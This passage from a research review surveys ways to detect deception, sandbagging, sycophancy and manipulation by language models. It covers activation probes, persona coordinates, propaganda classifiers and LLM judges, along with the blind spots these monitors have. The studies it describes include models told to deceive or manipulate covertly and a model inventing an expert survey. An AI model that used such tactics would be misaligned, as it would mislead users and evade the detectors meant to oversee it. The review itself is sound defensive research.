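| Role-play probe, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe, 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play probe, components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the insider-trading report, the ordinary probe achieved 47% of the above-chance performance of a probe trained on that dataset. Using the 19 components raised this to 87%. For sandbagging, the share rose from 29% to 44%. On the third test set, in which the trader has to confirm its story, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, and most of the methods did about equally well.

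These are new kinds of deception. In one of the role-play scenarios, a student invents an excuse for late homework, which has little in common with a model deliberately failing a test. The greedy search also shows that role-play answers contain enough information to build a fairly good sandbagging detector, because the weights came entirely from role-play.

It is hard to choose components that transfer. The ones that the role-play probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set of activations. Yoo and Skapars also tried the components that best separated honest from deceptive answers in the test dataset, but the resulting probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. This is probably because a component can separate the two kinds of answer in both datasets but in opposite directions, so a weight learned from role-play has the wrong sign for sandbagging.

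The main weakness is that little data supports the practical version. After Yoo and Skapars removed ambiguous answers, the training set had 172 deceptive answers and only 59 honest ones, all from one source. The gain on the insider-trading report is about 3.5 times its standard error by Hanley and McNeil's formula, treating the two scores as independent. The sandbagging gain is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so the true gain could easily be smaller than the measured one.

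It is also unclear how much GPT-5-mini's judgement contributed. The 19 components it selected outperformed both the 19 with the greatest variance and the 81 it rejected, which suggests that its ratings are somewhat informative. But it gave a rating of only 3 to one component that the greedy search chose for both the insider-trading report and sandbagging, because the component seemed to contrast talk of medical leave with talk of project status. Scoring many random sets of 19 components would show how often a random set does as well as GPT-5-mini's selection.

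### Coordinates made from personas

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) also restricts the probe to a few directions, but takes them from different data. It starts from the idea that a language model produces text by simulating a character. If deceptive answers in many situations come from similar characters, directions that distinguish deceptive characters from honest ones should transfer better than directions fitted to one dataset.

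Mahadik and Skapars asked Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to play eight deceptive personas, seven honest ones, and its default assistant. Each persona answered the same ten questions under two wordings of its instructions. The researchers averaged the layer-14 activations over all of a persona's answers to get one vector per persona, subtracted the average of all the persona vectors, and ran a principal component analysis. The first component cleanly separated the honest personas from the deceptive ones, with the default assistant close to the honest group.

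Projecting an answer's average activations *z* onto the first three components then gives the coordinates *z·u₁*, *z·u₂* and *z·u₃*. An ordinary logistic regression learns to classify the answer from these three numbers alone, so the probe can't use a shortcut unless the shortcut also shows up in those three directions.

Mahadik and Skapars trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Five of the datasets contain deception, including the convincing game, instructed deception and harm-pressure choice from Liars' Bench, and five contain sycophancy. They report that persona coordinates improved transfer for most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes did badly. Some results got worse, mainly where the training and test examples came from the same dataset. The method is therefore reasonable for someone who expects unfamiliar deception, but a bad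 choice for someone who already has examples of the deception they will meet.

The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, which is further evidence that one name can cover several distinct behaviours. Mahadik and Skapars also built coordinates from deceptive and sycophantic personas together, and these helped probes trained on one behaviour detect the other. This is a bigger step than transferring from one set of lies to another, although the coordinates already drew on both behaviours.

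Many of the individual comparisons are imprecise. The sycophancy test sets have between 22 and 40 answers, and with 20 answers of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08. A gain of 0.1 for one pair of datasets could be chance, although a consistent pattern over many pairs is less likely to be. Mahadik and Skapars also tried several other families of deceptive personas and found that adding more did not steadily improve performance. If they judged the personas by results on the same ten datasets, the reported gains are partly due to that search. They replicated the main findings on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but not on a model from another developer.

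The personas are unusually relevant to manipulation. One is a spin doctor who puts favourable facts first and leaves out damaging context, and another gives defensible half-disclosures. One question concerns a summary that is technically accurate but hides damage. The coordinates therefore come largely from paltering and omission, while the deception datasets consist mostly of outright lies. A natural next test would be the strategic omission and cherry-picked evidence in Eshuijs and colleagues' dataset, where persona coordinates could plausibly do better than they do on lies.

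### Five probe designs on new data

All these repairs leave the design of the probe largely fixed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) varies the design and keeps the training data fixed. It compares two ways of choosing the probe's weights, the difference of averages and logistic regression. Each can read either the last token or every token in the answer, and another version of logistic regression learns how much each token should count.

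The training data for deception follows the instruction-pair recipe, with 306 true facts. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer using only this data and kept two other datasets, AI Liar and Roleplaying, for testing. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions of each scenario contain exactly the same answer. For example, a salesperson says that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the system prompt determines whether this is true. In Roleplaying, the situation stays the same and the answers differ. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

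| Probe | New facts, same prompts | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Difference of averages, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic regression, learned weighting | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

Three designs score perfectly on new facts, so that test can't help a developer choose between them. Tests on new datasets can, but the ranking depends on the dataset, and the best design on AI Liar comes fourth on Roleplaying. A developer who picked a probe by its transfer to one new dataset couldn't be sure it was the best choice for the next.

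Bajwa and Poesio suggest that AI Liar is easier because it resembles the training data, where honest and deceptive examples also differ only in the system prompt. This fits the scores, but the two datasets differ in other ways, and AI Liar has only 54 examples. On Roleplaying, the best probe caught 7.8% of deceptive answers at a cut-off that allowed 1% false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on the same dataset with a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap to model size but did not test this.

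They also trained probes for sycophancy, using a user who claims to be a professor and states a belief about subjects such as cities or companies. The test set uses arithmetic instead, which changes the topic but not the kind of sycophancy. The best probe's score fell from 0.976 to 0.879, so even transfer across topics is not always as easy as it was in *Rift*.

A shortcut could explain much of what remains here too. Sycophantic answers always agree with the user, but so do 29% of the honest answers in the training data, because in those cases the user is right. Bajwa and Poesio included these so that a probe could not succeed by detecting agreement alone. But a probe that detected only agreement would still rank every sycophantic answer above the other 71% of honest answers and tie with the 29% that agree, for an AUROC of about 0.855. If the arithmetic questions have a similar mix, such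 a probe would score within the five probes' range of 0.802 to 0.879. Bajwa and Poesio note that they did not test the probes on sycophantic versus genuine agreement alone, where an agreement detector would get 0.5.

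## Text classifiers for persuasion techniques and manipulative chatbots

Text classifiers don't need access to a model's activations, so they also work on newspaper articles and on the output of closed chatbots. Researchers have built many such classifiers for propaganda, and their training sets distinguish up to 23 manipulation categories. These sets are well suited to testing transfer, but nearly all the published scores are for categories that the classifier was trained on.

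### How propaganda corpora label techniques

This field calls a manipulation category a technique. Lee and Lee described seven techniques in a 1939 book on the speeches of Father Coughlin, an American radio priest (*Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, 2025). In 2019, Da San Martino and colleagues extended the list to 18 and built the Propaganda Techniques Corpus from news articles. Annotators marked each passage that used a technique and named the technique. In the sentence "This reckless scheme will bankrupt every family in the state", an annotator might mark "reckless scheme" as loaded language and the whole sentence as an appeal to fear. *Experiments in Detecting Persuasion Techniques in the News* (2019) argues that such detail can make a detector more reliable and show readers why it flagged an article. A 2023 competition raised the number of techniques to 23 (*Towards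 Detecting Persuasion on Social Media*, 2025).

The labels are quite subjective. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) reports that the corpus's annotators' initial agreement on the phrase and its technique was only 0.24 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after they consolidated their labels with a third annotator.

A technique label also describes the form of an argument, and an honest argument can take the same form. *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection* (2023) illustrates the appeal to authority with a sentence reporting that the World Health Organisation considers a new medicine the most effective treatment. That sentence could be true and useful to a patient. The false-credentials texts in Eshuijs and colleagues' dataset were written in response to an instruction to mislead, so even a perfect detector of appeals to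 authority might do poorly on them.

Developers usually train a classifier on articles that contain all the techniques and test it on other articles that contain the same ones. These scores therefore don't measure whether a classifier trained on one technique can detect another.

### Macro and micro F1

Propaganda researchers mostly report F1 rather than AUROC. F1 combines precision, the share of the detector's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of real examples that it finds:

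*F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)*

*TP* is the number of examples found, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of examples missed. Suppose a detector looks for one common technique and one rare one.

| Technique | Found | False alarms | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (100 examples) | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Rare (10 examples) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.14 |
| Both, counts added | 81 | 23 | 29 | 0.76 |

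Macro F1 is the average of the two separate scores, 0.47. Micro F1, calculated from the combined counts, is higher at 0.76 because the common technique supplies most of the examples. A large gap between macro and micro F1 usually means the detector does badly on rare techniques.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists that includes a classifier for all 23 persuasion techniques. Averaged over nine languages, the classifier has a macro F1 of 23.7 and a micro F1 of 41.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. The tool also has a classifier for nine ways of framing a news story, whose macro and micro F1 are almost equal, at 59.9 and 61.7.

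Milner and colleagues give no scores for single techniques, but the averages limit what those scores could be. If the six most common techniques averaged 50, the other 17 would average only about 14. *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (2021) describes an older classifier with the same weakness. It scored very low on red herrings and straw men, which the paper attributes to a lack of examples. The classifier also recognised only 36.6% of the sentences without propaganda as clean, a false-alarm problem that the technique scores don't show.

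These classifiers have to name the technique, so low scores on rare techniques don't show that knowledge of the common ones fails to transfer. A classifier trained on 15 examples of straw man arguments may detect that a sixteenth is manipulative but label it a red herring, which counts as one miss and one false alarm. Testing transfer means checking whether the detector would flag the text at all, which requires a single score for manipulation.

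Three of the nine languages in the tool's test were absent from the training data, but the techniques were the same in all nine.

### A six-technique detector

Jose and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.82 for their detector, more than three times the macro F1 of the 23-technique classifier. They chose the six most frequent of the original 18 techniques (name-calling, loaded language, doubt, appeal to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation), which account for 75% of the labelled examples. Some of the omitted techniques had as few as 15 examples. They trained a separate classifier for each technique and worked only in English.

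The task was also easier because each classifier only had to decide whether a sentence contained its technique, without finding the exact phrase. Jose and colleagues say that this change raised F1 from 0.30 to 0.82, so most of the apparent advantage over the 23-technique classifier could come from how the task was defined. Working sentence by sentence also meant that they had to leave out repetition, which often spans several sentences. Cherry-picked evidence would be even harder to detect this way, because every sentence in a one-sided article may be unobjectionable.

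Unlike AUROC, F1 also depends on how common a technique is in the test set. A detector that catches 80% of appeals to fear and wrongly flags 10% of other sentences has an F1 of 0.84 if half of the test sentences are appeals to fear. If 5% are, its F1 is 0.43, because false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than two to one. F1 scores from test sets with different proportions therefore aren't directly comparable, even for the same technique.

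Jose and colleagues then tested whether their detectors transfer to text from a new source by using them on articles written by language models. Three experts labelled 200 articles by Llama 3.1. The detector's agreement with the experts was substantial for loaded language, moderate for four techniques and low for doubt, which the researchers dropped from their analysis. A classifier can evidently perform poorly on a technique it was trained on when the text comes from a different source.

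Their other detector, which judges whole articles, scored 0.98 on its own test set. It may have done so partly by recognising which collection an article came from. Of the 485 propaganda articles, 350 came from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, while 346 of the 359 ordinary articles came from a second collection. Classifying articles by collection alone would give an F1 of about 0.83. But the detector also agreed closely with the experts on Llama's articles, which came from neither collection, so it must have learned a good deal about propaganda itself.

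### Holding out a technique or changing the corpus

The direct test of transfer would be to train a classifier to separate manipulative from ordinary texts using, say, 17 techniques, then test whether it ranks texts that use an eighteenth above ordinary ones. Repeating this for every technique would show which ones a detector can recognise without examples. Because texts often combine techniques, every text containing the held-out technique would have to be removed from the training data, and the manipulative test texts would have to use only that technique.

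Searches of research on propaganda and manipulative dialogue turned up no experiment in which a classifier was trained on one category of manipulation and tested on others, though one may exist. They also turned up none in which a classifier was trained on one manipulation corpus and tested on another.

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest available result. Its corpus has 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, with labels for 11 techniques, including accusation and shaming. Three students judged each dialogue, and their agreement on whether it was manipulative was moderate (0.596, where 1 is perfect). The researchers trained classifiers on seven existing datasets about toxic language or mental health and tested them on manipulation.

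RoBERTa, a small language model that developers often adapt for classification, had macro F1 scores between 0.378 and 0.521 when trained separately on four of these outside datasets. It scored 0.651 when trained on the manipulation corpus itself. Macro F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for two classes, manipulative and not manipulative.

These scores are worse than they look. The corpus has more than twice as many manipulative dialogues as ordinary ones, so a classifier that labeled every dialogue manipulative would have a macro F1 of about 0.41, and one that chose labels at random with equal probability would score about 0.48. Training on the outside datasets therefore barely helped RoBERTa detect manipulation, and even training on the corpus's own data gave only a modest improvement over guessing.

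This is evidence that a toxicity detector makes a poor manipulation detector. It is much weaker evidence about transfer between kinds of manipulation, which may resemble each other more than they resemble hate speech or depression. Wang and colleagues also made the test unusually hard by selecting dialogues that contained phrases typical of manipulators or that a preliminary classifier had flagged. As a result, many of the non-manipulative dialogues in the corpus superficially resemble manipulation.

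Two datasets from 2025 make a better test possible. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReaMent, a corpus of 5,000 dialogues from real-world sources. ChatbotManip covers eight manipulation strategies that chatbots use in four everyday settings. But a classifier trained on film dialogues and tested on chatbot conversations would face new speakers, topics and techniques all at once, so a low score would be hard to interpret unless the experimenter also held out techniques within each corpus.

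### Labelling cues in chatbot conversations

Detecting manipulation by a chatbot in conversation has proved difficult. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that tells users which manipulative tactics a chatbot is using. The interface took the tactics from the chatbot's own plan, which a real user would not have access to. The researchers tried to build an independent classifier, but its kappa was below 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

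Labels taken from a chatbot's instructions add some error. In the experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a script determined when the chatbot should use a manipulative design pattern. Human coders found the intended pattern in 88% of those turns and some pattern in 2% of the turns meant to be neutral. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score about 0.89 against labels this accurate.

Akbulut and colleagues avoided this problem by having an LLM judge check every response for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. The responses came from conversations about public policy between Gemini 3 Pro and people in Britain, the United States and India. In both conditions, the model had a covert goal of winning the participant over to one side. In one, it was also instructed to use manipulative cues. In the other, it had no such instruction, and its prompt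 forbade it to deceive or invent misinformation.

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model had been told to use them and in 8.8% when it hadn't. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an out-group). Few of these flags are likely to be false alarms, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of responses in separate simulated conversations where the model just had to help someone reach a decision.

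The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% on a challenge set of borderline responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. That set contained no obviously clean responses, so the judge should make fewer errors on ordinary conversation. People also found these cases hard. On a small sample of them, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 and their agreement with lay raters was −0.046, where 0 is chance. Akbulut and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than laypeople do, but 0.15 is still very low agreement.

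Like the judge in JUSSA, this one works from written instructions, which gives it an advantage over a trained classifier. It could presumably look for a ninth cue, but only if someone thought of the cue and wrote a definition.

### Cues and changed minds

The share of responses with cues more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but the instruction made little difference to what participants came to believe about policy. Among those who began neutral or on the model's side, 56% moved strongly towards its position with the instruction and 55% without it, compared with 47% in a control group that read one-sided cards instead of talking to a model. The two versions also had similar success with participants who began on the other side. A cue detector would have rated the instructed version as far more manipulative, although the two were about equally persuasive.

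The result doesn't hold in the health experiment, where participants chose between two supplements. There, 55% of those who had preferred the other supplement switched when the model had the instruction, compared with 41% when it didn't. Akbulut and colleagues did not count cues in the health conversations because the judge had been validated only on policy conversations.

This may be partly because much of the persuasion was legitimate. A model can change someone's mind with relevant facts, and a manipulation detector should ignore that. But the model also had a hidden goal and argued for one side. None of the eight cues covers selective evidence or omission, so a detector can find every cue on its list and still miss paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements.

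Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. A detector that simply counted cues would therefore give its highest scores to some conversations that rarely changed participants' minds.

These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not adjust them for the number of tests they ran. The model may have used fear and guilt because a participant was already resisting, in which case the cues did not cause the failure. An experiment that randomly assigned cues to conversations could test whether they did.

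*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 manipulation strategies in simulated conversations between 13 language models and a GPT-4o "user". It doesn't report how accurately its judge detects each strategy, and it compares the judge with human annotators only on each conversation's total score. The correlation was 0.459 after adjusting for annotators' scoring habits. Two strategies, denying facts and doubling down on an error, never appeared in 13,000 conversations, so the study can't show whether the judge would catch them. The judge read the models' private reasoning as well as their replies, so its task was easier than that of a detector that sees only the text.

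The study suggests that the most common strategies may not be the most effective. Flattery and excessive empathy were among the most frequent, while faked authority and fabrication were rare. But a one-point rise in the average score for faked authority was associated with a 0.126 drop in the user's resistance, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.033 for flattery. If real users respond the same way, a detector could achieve a high micro F1 by catching the common strategies while missing the most harmful ones.

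Two features of the experiment give good reason to doubt those slopes. The same judge scored both the manipulation and the user's resistance, so a negative overall impression of a conversation could have worsened both scores. The simulated user was also instructed to waver with a probability of 30% to 60% whenever the model targeted one of its weaknesses, which builds part of the effect into the experiment. Akbulut and colleagues' human participants had no such instruction, so their results are better evidence that the number of cues poorly predicts how many people change their minds.

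## Manufactured consensus

Of Eshuijs and colleagues' nine steering vectors, only the one trained on manufactured consensus failed to improve the judge's performance. This result measures the category's value as a source of training examples, not how hard false claims of expert agreement are to detect. In an earlier version of the study, the judge did well when tested on manufactured consensus, provided it had a second answer for comparison. A better reason to expect difficulty is that a false claim of consensus can read exactly like a true one, but the nine-vector comparison was not designed to test that.

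### An invented survey about growth mindset

The dataset's instruction for this category is to make a view look widely accepted among experts, for instance with made-up statistics about what professionals believe. In one example about growth mindset, the idea that people can develop their abilities through effort, the provoked response cites a nonexistent survey of experts. The judge gave this response 2 out of 10 for manipulation when it read the response alone, and 7 when it also read the honesty-steered alternative.

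The 2 is understandable because growth mindset is familiar in education, and it sounds plausible that most experts in a survey would endorse it. If the alternative gives similar advice without a survey, the judge can see that the original answer added one to make its case look stronger.

But the judge would see the same contrast if the survey were real, since some honest answers cite surveys and others don't. The rise from 2 to 7 therefore shows that the judge became more suspicious, but not that it detected the fabrication. An experimenter could test this by replacing the invented survey with a genuine one and showing the judge the same alternative. If the score still rose to 7, the judge would be penalising any appeal to expert opinion that the alternative lacks.

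### Results as a test category

In the first version of the study, from May 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues found that, with the false-credentials vector, the judge improved more on manufactured consensus than on any other test category. Judges who saw the base and provoked responses side by side nearly always told them apart for manufactured consensus, but their verdicts on false credentials were inconsistent. Manufactured consensus was thus one of the easier categories to judge, even though it supplied the worst vector, while false credentials, which supplied the best, was one of the harder ones.

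A large improvement is ambiguous by itself, because a category can improve a lot only if it starts low. If the judge alone scores 0.97 on a category, no alternative can add more than 0.03. Manufactured consensus may therefore be hard to spot in a single response but easy to spot with a comparison, as happened with the growth mindset survey. The side-by-side verdicts are clearer evidence, because they show that the two kinds of response usually differ in a way that a judge can notice and interpret correctly.

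The exact ranking of categories deserves less weight, because the current dataset has 40 honest and 40 manipulative responses per category. At that size, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.044 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. That is three times the standard error of the pooled figure, so a new set of questions could easily put a different category first.

### Are the honest and manipulative answers too alike?

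Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that honest and manipulative answers in this category are too similar to produce a strong vector. This and the side-by-side verdicts, in which judges told the answers apart, can both be true because a judge and a steering vector use the difference between answers differently. A judge needs only one sentence about an invented survey to tell two answers apart, even if they are otherwise identical.

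The search for a vector depends on how unlikely the honest answer is under the instruction to manipulate. Suppose the honest answer has 100 tokens, and despite the instruction the model already gives 95 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other five a probability of 0.05. Raising those five to 0.9 lowers the loss by about 14. If 40 tokens had started at 0.05, raising them to 0.9 would lower it by about 116. In the first case, a small adjustment to the activations may be enough, but it may have little effect on other prompts.

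An honest answer that lacks a survey could easily resemble the first case. The loss measures each token given the honest tokens before it, so the missing survey matters mainly at the point where the model would have started to describe it. Once the honest answer moves on to its next piece of advice, the model may assign fairly high probability to the remaining words. By contrast, an honest answer to a false-credentials prompt can contain a whole sentence in which the speaker admits to being an AI, and the search can use every token of that sentence.

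The explanation is possible, but similarity between the two answers could also help. When they differ only in the manipulative part, the search has fewer irrelevant differences of tone and length to pick up. Researchers often construct closely matched pairs for this reason.

The cherry-picked-evidence vector scored only 0.009 higher. We would expect a larger gap if similarity between answers were the main cause of weak vectors, because an honest answer in that category should include the unfavourable evidence, which gives the search plenty of new tokens.

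The vector beat resampling by 0.068, which gives some support to the idea that it pointed in a useful direction but was too weak. That lead is about three times its standard error, even if the two scores are treated as independent, and about half the best vector's lead of 0.133. A strong vector that helped with some kinds of manipulation and did harm with others would also produce an intermediate lead like this.

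Experimenters could distinguish these cases without new training data. They could double the vector's strength and run the judge again. If the vector was just too weak, it should then do better. They could also calculate how likely each of the nine honest training answers was before steering. If the similarity explanation is right, the manufactured-consensus answer should have been among the most likely, and less likely answers should have produced better vectors across the nine categories.

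### Bad luck

Sampling error in the test texts can explain the vector's exact rank but probably not its poor result. Its measured gain over the judge alone is zero, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.04 if we treat the two scores as independent. The true gain could therefore match the hidden-premises vector's 0.026, and the cherry-picked-evidence vector could be the true worst of the nine.

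The nine vectors are much less likely to be equally good. Suppose each had a true AUROC of 0.884, the average of the nine. With a standard error of about 0.013, the lowest of nine independent scores would typically be around 0.865. It would be 0.846 or less only about once in 75 repetitions, and the shared test questions should make that even rarer.

An unlucky training example is harder to rule out. The nine scores have a standard deviation of about 0.022, and the manufactured-consensus vector is 1.7 standard deviations below the average. The lowest of nine random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. The manufactured-consensus score is therefore about as low as we would expect the lowest of nine to be if the category had no effect and only the choice of training example mattered.

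An example in this category could go wrong even if its answer is honest. An honest answer about growth mindset might truthfully say that many psychologists find the idea useful. Training on that answer would make the model more likely to write about what psychologists think, so the alternatives would contain the same kind of claim that the judge is supposed to notice. An honest answer that didn't mention psychologists' views would give a different vector.

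This makes the unlucky example at least as good an explanation as the similarity of the answers, and it requires no assumption specific to manufactured consensus. Training several vectors on different examples from the category would help decide between the two explanations.

### True and false claims of consensus

Suppose two chatbots each write, "In a survey of 400 paediatricians, 88% recommended this approach." One survey is real and the other is made up. The sentences are identical, so any detector that reads only the text must give them the same score. On a test set made entirely of such pairs, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, regardless of how much training data it had.

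This does not contradict the good results with a comparison, because the honest responses in Eshuijs and colleagues' dataset are answers to a plain prompt and were not deliberately filled with true claims of consensus. A detector could do well on such data just by recognising claims of consensus, true or false.

How well this shortcut works depends on the honest texts. Imagine a detector that gives a high score to every claim of expert agreement and a low score to everything else. If every manipulative text contains such a claim, and a share *q* of honest texts does too, then

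*AUROC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2*

The first term covers the honest texts that the detector ranks correctly, and the second covers the ties. The AUROC is 0.975 if 5% of the honest texts mention a real consensus, 0.70 if 60% do, and 0.5 if all do. Honest answers about vaccines or climate change often mention expert agreement because it is real and useful to know about. A detector that scored very well on questions about study habits could therefore raise many false alarms on these topics.

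A language model used as a judge has one advantage over a simple classifier, which is that it has learned a good deal about what experts think. If a response claims that most climate scientists reject human-caused warming, the judge can flag the claim as false without looking anything up. This learned knowledge helps much less when a response cites an invented survey to support a view that experts do hold, because the conclusion matches what the judge has learned and only the evidence is fake.

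Asking several judges does not necessarily solve the problem. *JuryProbe* (2026) examines panels of fact-checking language models, using claims deliberately altered to be false. It uses "false consensus" to mean that the judges agree on a wrong verdict, rather than to mean a false claim about experts. The table compares panels that had no reference material with panels that had evidence to check against.

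| What the experimenters altered | Claims | False consensus without evidence | False consensus with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 300 | 19.3% | 0% |
| A named entity | 300 | 3.0% | 0% |

Altered numbers got past the panels about six times as often as altered names. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. They reached false consensus on numbers 2.69 times as often as the experimenters' baseline predicted, and on names 13.19 times as often. A developer who assumed the judges' errors were independent would badly overestimate the protection a panel gives.

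The experimenters also used GPT-4o, a separate OpenAI model, to filter out alterations that might be too hard to detect. It classified 286 of the 300 altered names as detectable, but only 214 of the 300 altered numbers. The panels without evidence had a false-consensus rate of 15.9% on those 214 numbers, and the rate works out to about 28% on the other 86. Leaving out the hardest cases therefore lowers the false-consensus rate for altered numbers but does not eliminate it.

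These figures support the case for outside facts, since a made-up survey result is also a false number that looks reasonable. Zero errors in 300 claims is also a strong result, although the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. But an invented survey is harder to detect than an altered number. If someone changes 62% to 82%, the original source contradicts the new figure, but there may be no document that contradicts an invented survey. The checker can then only fail to find the survey, and small professional surveys are often hard to find even when they exist.

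A practical checker might therefore have to test instead whether the response gives enough detail for a reader to trace the survey. "Most experts agree" without a name, date or source would then count against a response whether or not it was true. This is a reasonable standard for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but it measures how well the answer supports its claims rather than whether it manipulates. A model could also meet the standard by inventing a citation, so the checker would have to look up each one.

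A probe may also get information from the model's activations. On Bajwa and Poesio's AI Liar dataset, where the system prompts differed, identical wording did little to hinder the best probes. It could hinder them seriously when the model invents a survey without being told to and has no record of whether the survey exists.

### Bandwagon and ad populum

Older text classifiers provide a partial test, because several lists of propaganda techniques include bandwagon, an appeal to join in because everyone else does. These classifiers provide little evidence, though. Jose and colleagues left bandwagon out of their six-technique detector, and Milner and colleagues report no separate score for it.

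*Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection* reports tests on news articles from a 2020 competition, with 371 articles for training and 75 for testing. One of the competition's 14 labels combined two techniques that have little in common. Bandwagon means promoting an idea on the grounds that many people hold it, and *reductio ad Hitlerum* means discrediting an idea by associating it with a hated group.

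A score for the combined label can't show how well a classifier detects bandwagon, the appeal to popularity. Suppose the test articles contain 8 cases of bandwagon and 12 of *reductio ad Hitlerum*. A classifier that finds ten of the *reductio* cases but only one of the bandwagon cases, with three false alarms, would still have a respectable F1 of 0.65 for the combined label.

The researchers gave GPT-4 one example of each technique and asked it to label the articles. Its micro F1 was 58.1%, compared with 63.4% for a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on the data. When the prompt also asked GPT-4 to reason about its labels, its micro F1 was almost unchanged at 57.3%, but its F1 was zero for five of the 14 techniques.

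The researchers say GPT-4's training data probably covered bandwagon and *reductio ad Hitlerum* poorly. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not disclosed that data. GPT-3, an older model that they trained on the competition's articles, tended to predict only the labels that were common in training, such as loaded language. Its low score on bandwagon could therefore reflect a shortage of examples more than any difficulty with the technique. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

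Even a good score on bandwagon would be weak evidence that a detector can recognize manufactured consensus. Bandwagon appeals usually cite what the public thinks or does, and they need not involve a falsehood. "Seven in ten residents support the new stadium, and you should too" is bandwagon even if the poll is genuine. A false claim that seven in ten economists expect the stadium to pay for itself is manufactured consensus, even if it never urges the reader to join anyone. In that list of techniques, the claim about economists would fit better under appeal to authority.

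Datasets of logical fallacies have a related label, *ad populum*, for arguments that a claim is true because many people believe it. This label may be unusually easy to detect, because a classifier could do well on typical sentences such as "Everybody uses this brand, so it must be the best" by looking for words like "everybody", "most people" and "millions". A high score on such sentences would be evidence that the classifier recognises a form of argument, but not that it can tell whether everybody really does use the brand.

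Training on the *ad populum* label may even lead a detector to look for the wrong thing. An *ad populum* argument is fallacious because it infers that a claim is true from its popularity, even if the claim really is popular. Reports of a real scientific consensus use very similar words, so the detector could learn to flag honest summaries of expert opinion. It might also miss an invented survey described in dry academic language.

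A fairer test would pair true and false claims of consensus that share the same wording. For example, one text could say that most astronomers consider Pluto a dwarf planet, and the other that most astronomers consider it a star. A classifier that relied on phrases such as "most astronomers" would then score close to 0.5. Half of the pairs should concern well-known subjects and half obscure ones, because a language model could judge claims about well-known subjects from memory. The difference in scores between the two halves would show how much the detector depends on memorized facts.

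### Consensus faked by many accounts

"Manufactured consensus" also refers to campaigns in which one organisation runs many social media accounts made to look like independent people. No single message has to contain a claim about what others think. Five hundred accounts can each post "I'm voting against this", and readers wrongly infer that many people agree.

A detector that scores one text at a time has almost no evidence of manufactured consensus, because each message could have come from a sincere person. The evidence is in how the accounts behave as a group, such as when they post, which links they share and whether they repeat each other's phrases. If 200 independent people each posted about a subject once a day at random times, an average ten-minute period would contain one or two of their posts, so sixty posts in ten minutes would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

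A burst of similar posts may still be innocent, since a news report or an open appeal from a campaign group can make many real people post at once. Investigators therefore look for several signs together, including accounts that one operator created at the same time. Language models make similar wording a less reliable sign, because an operator can have every account express the same view in different words. Investigators can still check timing and shared control of the accounts, but a probe or a judge that reads a single chatbot response has none of this information. Good results on invented expert surveys would therefore not show how well a detector finds networks of fake accounts, or vice versa.
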